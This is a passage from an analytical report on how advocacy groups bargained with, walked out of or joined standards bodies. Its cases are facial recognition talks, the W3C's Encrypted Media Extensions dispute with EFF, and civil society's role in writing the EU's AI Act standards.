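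If the advocates had stayed, they might have turned some of the encouragements into plain recommendations, and perhaps won a right to have templates deleted. They would almost certainly not have won consent, which the associations had refused in the simplest case. Kaminski (2016) explains why in *When the Default Is No Penalty*. Companies bargain seriously if they expect something worse, such as strict regulation, when talks fail. With little federal privacy law and little enforcement, these companies lost nothing if the talks failed, and a code they might have to obey was worse for them than no agreement. In France, by contrast, environmental groups negotiated a register of nanomaterials with a government that had promised to legislate.

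After the walkout, no one could claim that the code represented consumers, and newspapers, which had rarely covered the sixteen months of meetings, reported the advocates' departure. The nine advocates had also hoped the walkout would lead officials to reconsider using such talks to make privacy rules, and De Mooy hoped Congress would take an interest. Congress passed no law on commercial facial recognition in the years that followed, and in 2020 GAO reported that companies still did not have to follow any of the voluntary frameworks.

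### What the Illinois law achieved

Illinois had passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, six years before NTIA's first meeting. The ACLU's Illinois branch had campaigned for a law after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, leaving people unsure who might buy their prints. The act requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and to get a written release. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or deliberate.

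The right to sue mattered most. In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook over its photo-tagging system. Roberts reports that the industry quietly tried to have the law revoked the following May and failed. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing any further injury. Facebook settled for $650 million. In November 2021 it shut down the tagging system worldwide and announced that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was only one cause.

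In 2020 the ACLU and several other groups also used the Illinois law to sue Clearview AI, a start-up that fit the advocates' example of a company nobody had heard of. Clearview had gathered some three billion pictures from the web without permission, according to Hughes Hubbard's *GAO Report*, and sold a service that could identify strangers from their faces. In a 2022 settlement, it accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on selling its database of faces to most private companies, though it could still sell to police forces outside Illinois. The plaintiffs thus got from one company roughly what nine organisations had failed to get the industry to promise voluntarily.

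Texas's 2009 law also requires consent, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The state first used it against a large technology company in 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent, Meta, which paid $1.4 billion in 2024. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had begun suing such companies in 2015. Most of the Illinois suits, though, are against employers whose staff clock in with a fingerprint, and have nothing to do with strangers in the street. In 2024, after a court had ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, the Illinois legislature limited each person to a single award.

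### City bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition, after a campaign led by the ACLU's Northern California branch. More than a dozen cities followed, among them Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. These laws covered government use, which NTIA had excluded from the talks over the ACLU's objection. A few cities went further. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, a stricter rule than the consent requirement advocates had sought in 2015.

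Technology companies responded by calling for a federal law and publishing frameworks of their own, which MuckRock's *As facial recognition begins to face regulatory scrutiny* describes as a bid to outpace local legislation. The walkout may have weakened that effort. If the ACLU and EFF had endorsed the federal code, lobbyists could have cited it to city councils and state legislators as proof that the problem was being handled, but the groups had publicly disowned it. This effect is plausible but unproven, and the groups could have achieved it just as well by staying to the end and refusing to endorse the result, as the Consumer Federation had done with NTIA's earlier code on mobile apps.

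The bans have been less durable than the Illinois law. New Orleans partly lifted its ban in 2022, less than two years after passing it, so that police could use the technology to investigate violent crime. Under most of these ordinances, residents cannot collect damages when an officer breaks the rules, and officers have found ways around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches on their behalf.

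## Copy protection in web browsers: the EFF joins the W3C, bargains and resigns

When EFF quit the facial recognition talks in June 2015, it was already two years into a longer dispute at the W3C over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets web browsers play copy-protected video. EFF had joined the W3C as a full member to keep copy protection out of its standards. It later offered to accept EME if companies promised not to use a particular law to sue researchers and others, and it resigned after they refused. Unlike Do Not Track, which failed because hardly any company acted on it, EME had the support of every major browser before the W3C approved it.

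### Paying members and a Director

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the W3C in 1994 and was its Director throughout the dispute. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, but W3C members pay annual dues. *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (Halpin, 2017) counts 475 members, with dues from $7,900 for a non-profit to $77,000 for a large company. Halpin worked for the W3C and resigned over EME, so he writes as a critic.

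Each member appoints one person to the Advisory Committee and has one vote there, so EFF's vote counted as much as Google's. Companies had far more weight in the working groups, which write the standards. In the group responsible for EME, 53% of participants came from makers of browsers and copy-protection software and 4% from civil society, by Halpin's preliminary count, which excludes experts invited by the W3C.

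Critics could file a formal objection to a working group's charter, which defines what the group may work on. They could also object when a draft became a Candidate Recommendation, ready for testing in browsers, and when members reviewed it for approval as a Recommendation, the W3C's name for a finished standard. Staff would look for a compromise. If they found none, Berners-Lee decided, and he could overrule the objectors as long as he answered them in writing. If more than 5% of members then supported an appeal, the whole membership voted on the decision. No member had ever used the appeal procedure.

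### How a browser plays a protected film

Film studios generally require streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software that controls what viewers can do with a film. Browsers once could not run DRM themselves, so viewers installed plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight. In February 2012, several W3C members proposed EME to replace these plug-ins, according to W3C (2016). EME's editors came from Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

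EME is a set of commands that connects a web page to DRM software in the browser:

1. The browser finds that a video is encrypted and alerts the page.
2. The page asks whether the browser has a DRM system that the streaming service accepts.
3. The DRM component, called a content decryption module (CDM), generates a request for a licence, and the page passes it to the service's licence server.
4. The server checks that the viewer may watch the film and returns a licence with the keys. The CDM uses the keys to decrypt the video.

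The standard specifies the messages but leaves the internal workings of the CDM to its maker. Every browser with EME must support one simple key system, Clear Key, which performs no DRM, and the W3C conceded that Clear Key might not satisfy film distributors. A browser maker that wants to support Netflix therefore needs a closed module from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple. The W3C often pointed out, correctly, that EME was not itself DRM, but Halpin could not see any other use for it.

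### The law behind the objections

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits breaking the technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. The EU, Canada and others have similar laws. The prohibition can apply even to someone with a lawful reason, such as copying a short scene for teaching.

Security researchers often have to get past a protection to find the flaws behind it, and publishing a flaw may help someone else break in. The DMCA has an exception for security testing, but Halpin explains that it may stop protecting researchers who tell anyone besides the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer never fixes the flaw. EFF collected statements from researchers who had held back. Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes, had left several insulin pumps unexamined on a lawyer's advice. He did not trust the untested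 pumps, so he injected insulin by hand several times a day.

These examples came from other industries, and Halpin knew of no lawsuit over EME in 2017. EFF predicted that companies would use the same law against people who found flaws in CDMs, which would soon be on billions of devices.

The accessibility problem was less obvious, because EME does not block captions or audio descriptions, and the W3C's tests found no barrier to using them. In its appeal, EFF argued that the difficulty was in creating such aids. A program could scan Netflix's whole catalogue for flashing lights that might trigger an epileptic seizure, for example, but only by breaking the encryption. Nobody could check that many films by hand. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer who represented EFF at the W3C, named six members that wanted protection for people who add accessibility features, among them Britain's Royal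 National Institute of Blind People (Doctorow 2017). He believed that these were all the members representing people with sensory or physical disabilities.

### From objection to offer

EFF had some experience with DRM committees. In 2002 it had joined industry talks on copy protection for digital television, which led to a US government rule that a court later struck down. In May 2013 it moved from invited expert to full W3C member and, a week later, filed a formal objection to any work on DRM. More than 20,000 people and groups had already protested. That autumn Berners-Lee overruled EFF, deciding that protected video was within the working group's scope.

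EFF stayed in the W3C, although it warned that photographers, font designers and publishers would now ask for DRM too. It had a stronger bargaining position in January 2016, when the working group's charter was about to expire. EFF offered to stop opposing EME if the group's participants signed a binding covenant never to use section 1201 or similar laws to sue anyone for breaking the DRM in an EME system, publishing software that departed from the standard, or disclosing a flaw. Participants could still sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

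EFF modelled the covenant on the W3C's patent policy, under which members let everyone use the patents needed for a web standard without paying. It also argued that the covenant would require companies to give up almost nothing. Doctorow (2016) reported that EFF had analysed 46 major court decisions on the DMCA's ban and that the covenant would not have prevented any of those claims.

The covenant would nevertheless have been a large concession for companies. It would have protected researchers and anyone who built an unapproved video player or a tool for removing the DRM. A company that objected to such a tool would have had to prove copyright infringement or some other wrong, which is usually harder than proving that the tool bypasses DRM. The 46 cases show that companies that went to court had other claims available, but not how much companies valued the threat of section 1201 in disputes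 that never reached a judge.

The W3C set up a task force, which discussed the covenant for several months and exchanged hundreds of emails. In April 2016 Berners-Lee extended the working group's charter without the covenant. The W3C explained that the large majority of members had refused both EFF's text and a variant from another member. Doctorow then proposed that EME should not become a Recommendation until the group agreed on some covenant. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, ruled that the subject was outside the group's charter. EFF filed another formal objection in June.

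The W3C and EFF disagreed about whether members had voted on the covenant. The W3C mentioned a version "they voted on", while EFF later appealed on the ground that the question had never been put to the membership. Halpin agrees that there was no formal vote. There may have been an informal poll, but outsiders can't check because discussions in the Advisory Committee are confidential. This confidentiality also meant that EFF could publish its own arguments but not the replies.

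In January 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections again. He offered voluntary guidelines on how companies should treat researchers who report flaws, with Netflix's programme as the starting point. Halpin reports that the guidelines gained no support and were not adopted, since most companies already had their own policies.

Joseph Lorenzo Hall of CDT made the last attempt at a compromise that June. He proposed a much narrower covenant, limited to researchers looking for privacy and security flaws, and thought that about 23 objections to EME gave Berners-Lee firm grounds for adopting one. Doctorow called it only the second meaningful compromise anybody had offered but rejected it, partly because it ignored accessibility. Mark Watson of Netflix recalled that a similar proposal from the Russian company Yandex had attracted little interest. Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, noted that neither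 Netflix nor EFF supported Hall's version.

EFF probably didn't lose a deal by refusing, because Netflix gave no sign that it would accept one. But the refusal spared the companies from having to reject, on its own merits, a deal that protected only security researchers.

### The W3C's reasons

Berners-Lee published his reasoning on the W3C's blog in February 2017, in *On EME in HTML5*. He argued that a ban would change nothing, because "W3C does not have any power to forbid anything". Browser makers would develop EME elsewhere, and film companies could always send viewers to an app or a set-top box.

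Berners-Lee also thought viewers were safer with EME than with apps. An app can record which parts of a film somebody watches and, if the user grants access, read their calendar. A browser can run the CDM in a sandbox, which limits what the CDM can reach on the computer and what it can send out. He wanted films to stay on the web so that people could link to them and discuss them. He disliked DRM, and wrote that section 1201 put innocent researchers at risk of "dire punishment".

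Watson (2017), writing for Netflix, also pointed out that under EME the browser maker chooses the DRM software and is responsible for it, whereas with plug-ins the content provider had chosen it. Browser makers have strong reasons to protect their users, so this was an improvement over Flash and Silverlight, which were also closed software.

However, the safety argument was weaker than it looked. Berners-Lee acknowledged that the standard does not define how far a sandbox must protect the user. Halpin found that the W3C's test suite did not check the privacy requirements, and argued that a flaw in a CDM could expose other pages that shared the browser's memory. Viewers also lost the option of refusing DRM by declining to install a plug-in. Halpin suggested that browsers ask permission the first time a site used DRM, as they do for the camera and microphone, but the working group considered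 such prompts annoying and confusing. In Pitts (2017), *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*, the Ethereum Foundation, a W3C member that supports the Ethereum blockchain, complained that no major browser had let people turn the DRM off.

### The Free Software Foundation's campaign

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) promotes software that anyone may study, change and share, and DRM conflicts with all three. The FSF opposed EME from outside the W3C through its Defective by Design campaign. According to *Fighting DRM in HTML, again* (Willis, 2016), the campaign's petition had support from 26 organisations and more than 33,000 individuals by March 2016. Supporters sent in photographs of themselves with anti-DRM signs and picketed a W3C meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

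The FSF wanted more than EFF's covenant and asked W3C members to pledge to reject EME and any later DRM standard. *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, from the FSF's Defective by Design campaign, answered his claim that he was powerless. It conceded that a refusal would not stop companies using DRM, but argued that it would weaken DRM's public standing and show that a famous figure was willing to oppose the companies.

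The campaign got the W3C's attention but did not change its course. The W3C invited free-software supporters to talk to its staff and published a fact sheet defending EME. In late 2016 Berners-Lee asked the Advisory Committee whether to give the working group more time. Defective by Design's *Tim Berners-Lee just gave us an opening to stop DRM* took this as a sign that the protests were influencing him, and predicted that he would not override the members. Berners-Lee overruled the objectors a few weeks later.

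A group demanding total rejection can make a more moderate one look reasonable, and Willis thought the covenant could break the deadlock for much the same reason. But the companies evidently did not feel enough pressure from the FSF to need the EFF's moderate alternative.

### The decision, the appeal and the vote

On 6 July 2017 the W3C announced that Berners-Lee had approved EME. The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* answers seven groups of objections. To address concerns about protecting users, the editors gathered the limits on CDMs, including a ban on contacting the network directly, into one section. They also clarified that captions and similar aids must remain available in usable form. Berners-Lee agreed that libraries should receive unencrypted copies of films but considered this a matter for copyright law.

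He overruled the objections about the covenant because he thought a minority of members should not block work that the W3C had chartered without a covenant. The W3C recommended that companies not use the DMCA to prevent security and privacy research, but nothing obliged them to comply.

EFF appealed within a week, briefly withdrew the appeal because Doctorow was busy teaching, and filed it again on 21 July. It asked the W3C to poll members on whether to negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. Mercier (2017) announced ten days later that more than 5% of members had backed the appeal, but the ballot let members only approve or reject the decision to publish, with no option for those who wanted EME with a covenant.

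The vote ended in mid-September with 108 in favour, 57 against and 20 abstentions, according to W3C (2017). Fewer than half of the members voted. Excluding abstentions, 65% supported publication and 35% opposed it. The W3C required only a simple majority. An ISO draft with the same figures would have missed both of ISO's thresholds, although an ISO committee might have discounted some of the legal objections as not technical.

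The W3C published the EME standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day. In its letter, EFF accused a core of EME's supporters of imposing their will on a sizeable group of objectors. It also said the W3C had offered only a non-binding discussion group, which would report long after EME was finished.

In W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, Jaffe wrote that critics had raised valid issues about security, privacy and accessibility, and that the working group had improved the text as a result. He had an interest in showing that the process worked. By the W3C's own account, the July changes to the security section mostly rearranged existing requirements. Critics may have had more influence on earlier drafts, but browser makers' engineers also had good reasons to restrict a closed component inside their products.

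### What leverage EFF had

Netflix began using EME in 2013, the year Berners-Lee overruled EFF's first objection. By 2016 Chrome, Internet Explorer, Edge, Safari and Firefox all supported it. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME*, a trade press article, predicted that formal approval would change little commercially. EFF's objections helped to delay that approval, but the delay hardly affected companies because they were already using the draft.

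EFF's consent was therefore worth little to the companies it was bargaining with. Berners-Lee thought the covenant failed partly because EFF lacked leverage and partly because the companies in the working group were not the ones likely to sue. EFF had already disputed the second point, arguing that DRM makers could often sue more easily than the studios and that many DRM makers were members.

The patent policy was a poor precedent for the covenant because companies that give up royalties on their web patents get the same promise from their competitors, whereas under the covenant they would have given up a legal weapon against outsiders in return for an end to EFF's objections. Halpin, who sympathised with EFF, also thought many companies found the covenant unacceptable because they saw no clear benefit in it.

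The W3C had more to withhold than EFF did. It could offer royalty-free patent commitments, staff support and its reputation as a guardian of the open web. Companies had spent years seeking its approval, which suggests they valued these things, even if they could manage without them. Berners-Lee could have made a covenant a condition of approval. He was probably right that the companies would then have gone ahead without the W3C, but he never tested this.

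EFF might have done better by offering the covenant in 2013, before the browsers had adopted EME, instead of asking the W3C to drop the subject altogether. The offer would then have reached companies that still wanted the W3C's help, though they might well have refused it too. More than four years inside the W3C gave EFF a public record of who had objected and why, which it used when it left. Leaving did not cut EFF off completely, since it later backed Global Privacy Control.

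### Afterwards

In a 2023 addition to *General Computation, Digital Rights Management, and FOSS* (2013), Berners-Lee wrote that people had used EME very widely, but that Netflix, YouTube and others still tried to move viewers to their apps, where the companies had more control and could store far more data on the viewer's device. EME had kept films available on the web, as he had hoped, but had not removed the companies' incentive to draw people away from the web. Users still had no control over the DRM component.

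The W3C no longer leaves formal objections to one person. If staff cannot resolve an objection, a W3C Council decides it. The Council consists mainly of the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, and W3C members elect most of their participants, according to W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023). The Council must explain its decisions, and members can still appeal. EFF's case may have made the weakness of the old system more visible, but the W3C needed new rules anyway because it had no procedure for replacing Berners-Lee. A Council chosen largely by the members who backed EME by nearly two to one might well have approved it too.

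Another change could help critics more. W3C (2025) added a stage for settling disputes over a charter before members review it. EFF lost its first objection in such a dispute, over whether DRM belonged in a working group's scope.

EFF had also been trying to limit the law itself. When the W3C renewed the working group without a covenant in April 2016, its *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* credited EFF with obtaining from the Library of Congress a DMCA exemption for security researchers. The Library considers such requests every three years. The exemption did not depend on any company's signature, but it was temporary and applied only in the United States. In 2016 EFF also sued on behalf of Matthew Green, a cryptographer who had endorsed the covenant, to have section 1201 declared unconstitutional. A federal appeals court rejected that challenge in August 2024.

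## AI standards bodies in 2025 and 2026

The European Union has given its AI standards much more weight than a W3C standard such as EME, which has no legal force of its own and which companies were free to ignore. Under the AI Act of 2024, systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the committee that writes those standards settles much of what the law will require in practice. Consumer groups and trade unions have joined the committee, and other critics have attacked it from outside. Groups that want to halt AI development seem mostly to have ignored it.

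### The committees

International AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Its best-known text, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, and auditors can certify companies against it. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits for outsiders, lists dozens of other SC 42 projects, including guidance on human oversight, a format for reporting AI incidents, and methods of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

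CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. As at ISO, national standards bodies vote and individual experts write the texts. JTC 21's experts do this in five working groups. According to the Luxembourg government website Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in preparation. JTC 21 matters more to critics than any other AI committee because the European Commission sent its request for AI Act standards only to CEN and CENELEC.

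The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI. The profile has also begun to have legal force, because a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies that follow it a defence if the state sues them. Civil society groups could comment on NIST's drafts, but a government can undo any changes they win. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

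The largest AI developers also have their own organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies that build the most capable models. Other bodies are easier to take part in, including the engineers' association IEEE and the IETF, which has a group on AI preferences.

### How a standard becomes a way to obey the law

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and policing. Its requirements for the high-risk uses are broad. After a company has reduced the risks of a system, for example, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not say how much risk that is. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which normally go through five steps:

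1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request. In May 2023 it asked for AI standards on ten subjects.
2. A working group of JTC 21 drafts the text. Commission officials observe and advise but do not write.
3. In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A draft needs the support of enough countries, and of countries with enough of the total population.
4. The national bodies take a final decision, called the formal vote.
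5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The presumption of compliance begins only then.

A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses its own compliance. But makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an independent body has to inspect the system.

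Only one of the requested standards has reached the last step, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The other entries below draw on ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) and CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026). "prEN" marks an unfinished European standard.

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
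|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the *Official Journal* since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry began in mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Went to the Commission for review early in 2026; unfinished |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission for review early in 2026; unfinished |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026; unfinished |
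| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026; unfinished |
| None yet | General-purpose AI models | The Commission has made no request |

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the AI Act's standards in April 2025 and a second that August. In May 2026 the EU's Parliament and governments amended the Act, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring would have applied from August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and most of its other rules since August 2026.

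The late standards therefore delayed the law, while companies could go on selling high-risk systems. When five European governments froze GM approvals in 1999, they delayed the crops, but critics who slow down JTC 21 mostly delay protections, at least until December 2027. After that date, opponents of facial recognition may welcome any gap in the standards, because it would bring in the independent inspectors.

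### The first standard fails a vote

Work on EN 18286, the quality management standard, seemed to be going smoothly in October 2025, when the working group agreed unanimously on a draft. The same month, the technical board that oversees all CEN and CENELEC committees adopted emergency measures for JTC 21. Under these measures, a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and small groups of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed texts. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns.

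The measures probably disadvantaged small organisations most. Consumer and labour groups may attach a formal opinion to a draft at both the enquiry and the formal vote, and the shortcut removes the second opportunity. Small drafting groups also suit people who can work on standards full time.

The shortcut did not help EN 18286. When the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had missed both thresholds and JTC 21 had received 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed comments. CEN and CENELEC approved a revised text in June. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's reference in the *Official Journal* on 19 October.

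Outsiders cannot easily tell whose objections defeated the first draft, since companies that found it too strict had as much reason to want changes as consumer groups that found it too weak. Ordinary voting gave everyone another round of debate, which the emergency measures would have cut short.

### Two counts of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who write AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to make one for *Bias baked in* (January 2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom others described as members and a few found through conference profiles and similar pages.

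Of the 143 people identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group.

The list is incomplete, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. It also relies on what people post about themselves. The group seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect a bias from this, because consultants sell their expertise and so have more reason than trade unionists to advertise a seat on a standards committee.

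In the spring of 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent participants a questionnaire, and 146 of the 195 eligible people answered. Citing the survey, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's newsletter warned that the sample might not be representative.

Both counts could be roughly right, because some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. If all 24 consultants on the Observatory's list had done so, companies would make up only 38% of the list and everyone else 62%. The dispute is therefore largely about whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose.

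Head counts also don't measure voting power, which belongs to national standards bodies. Their AI committees have even fewer critics. The Observatory found that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, as did about 4% of the French committee's. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, each of which may send experts to Europe. One unnamed expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on.

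### A complaint from outside

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public.

The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. It also argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the *Official Journal* cites it. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had won a ruling from the EU's highest court in March 2024 that the public may see harmonised standards that are part of EU law. By the Commission's reasoning,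 that ruling should now cover EN 18286, but people who want to influence a standard need to see it in draft.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews each text before approving it. The Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. The complaint led to no new duties, but it did lead the Commission to explain in writing how it monitors JTC 21 and which groups take part.

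### What consumer groups and unions can show

EU law gives four organisations a place in European standard-setting. Two are ANEC and ECOS, the consumer and environmental groups from the nanotechnology committees, and the others are ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards for small firms. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, explains that all four attend technical committees as non-voting observers and have the same rights as other experts in the working groups. They can also submit a formal opinion, which voters see during the ballot.

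In its contribution to the presentation, ETUC called the right of opinion "nice to have" but said it had "limited teeth". The unions could try to win votes through the national bodies, but they do not have an expert for each of the 34 members. ETUC has 3.6 full-time-equivalent staff and about 14 to 17 experts for all of its standards work, which ranges from face masks to wind turbines. EU funding for that work averages about €366,000 a year, compared with €1.37 million for ANEC. At ISO, ETUC has no automatic right to attend.

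The groups have done well at getting positions in JTC 21. ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC recently became its co-chair. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards. ANEC has experts in every working group. It used a foundation grant to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries in 2025, as ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes, and to draw up a checklist of fundamental rights for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts.

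There is much less evidence about how civil society groups affected the texts of the standards. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 "from the beginning" but does not identify any clause that resulted from its work. ETUC's experts met on 13 June 2025 to agree on comments on the quality and risk management drafts. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* mentions the comments but does not report whether the drafters accepted them. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the versions before and after these contributions.

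The clearest change critics of industry's position can point to is in the definition of risk. According to an unnamed expert who sat on both committees, large American companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for an organisation, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed a threat to somebody's rights against its own opportunities for profit.

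JTC 21 argued about this for more than a year, then decided to go through the ISO text line by line and write a European standard that departed from it wherever the Act required. The same expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in the European committee. ANEC wanted a European standard of this kind. Its representatives say in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC* that they expected European standards to address fundamental rights and not just adopt international texts. But the Commission had also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, so both the law and the institution that approves the standards supported the experts who objected.

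Two of the unfinished drafts have clauses that matter to these groups. The risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people, but the Act already requires companies to consider both. The draft on bias covers only bias that a system's provider or user did not intend, so deliberately treating groups of people differently is presumably left to equality law.

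### Joining to write the safeguards

ANEC argues that civil society should join because the Act left important words undefined, and somebody in a working group will define them. The Act does not specify when bias in a system is unwanted, for example. Companies will follow the standard's definitions because that is the easiest way to show compliance.

The small number of active writers strengthens this argument. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. One competent consumer expert among five writers could have an effect, even if companies have many more listed members. Such experts are hard to find, though, and ANEC advises newcomers that many organisations will need to hire one. Gaining access can also be slow. An expert from another non-profit group waited nine months to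 get access to documents.

### Keeping decisions about rights out of the committee

Other critics take part but object to what the committee has to decide. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had used harmonised standards for things like the flammability of toys, but never before to show that a product respects fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in its 2023 report *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies might lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about rights, and recommended ways to bring more civil society groups into those bodies.

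ETUC has the most developed version of this position. In *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), an article ETUC sponsored in Social Europe, ETUC's deputy general secretary Claes-Mikael Ståhl argues that standardisation should stop where it affects the exercise of fundamental rights and must not displace collective bargaining between unions and employers. He argues that unions still need seats and money to influence what remains, such as health and safety. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, takes a similar view.

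This division would be easier to apply to some questions than to others. A standard could tell a company how to measure whether its hiring software wrongly rejects more women than men, and legislators could decide how large a difference to allow. But the choice of test affects the result. Someone also has to judge whether a data set represents the population well enough, and that technical judgement has consequences for the people the data set leaves out. ETUC responds by taking part in standard-setting while campaigning to limit what standards bodies may decide.

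If standards bodies gave up these decisions, someone else would have to make them. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this for now. In October 2026 it proposed new rules on standard-setting that would clarify when it can use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Parliament and governments still have to agree on the rules, so ETUC and ANEC can argue for their limits before legislators.

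### The case for staying out

Organisations that want a pause in AI development, or a ban on some kinds of AI, have good reason to avoid JTC 21. The Commission asked it for standards that help companies put high-risk systems on the market. The risk management draft describes how a company can reduce risks to an acceptable level, so participants cannot use it to argue that society should do without a whole category of system. Politicians wrote the Act's bans, which are in a different part of the law. The amendment of May 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

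Refusers can also point out that institutions cite participants to defend the standards process. When the Ombudsman asked whether the process was inclusive, the Commission listed the work of ANEC and ETUC, the posts they held, and other groups that took part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights. The list was accurate, and it helped the Commission answer another civil society group's complaint about corporate dominance. ANEC and ETUC had their own reasons for taking part and still criticise the system, but they could not control how the Commission used their participation.

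Many opponents of unrestricted AI development have turned to governments. In September 2025 more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations called for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026. The main weakness of staying out of technical standards work is that a treaty would also need definitions and tests. Governments that agreed to ban a dangerous kind of model would have to specify how to identify one, and companies would offer to write those specifications.

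### Leaving the Partnership on AI

The best-known exit by an AI critic was in October 2020, when Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI, a body without legal power. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in 2016, and it brought companies together with universities and non-profit groups to write recommendations on responsible AI. Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking.

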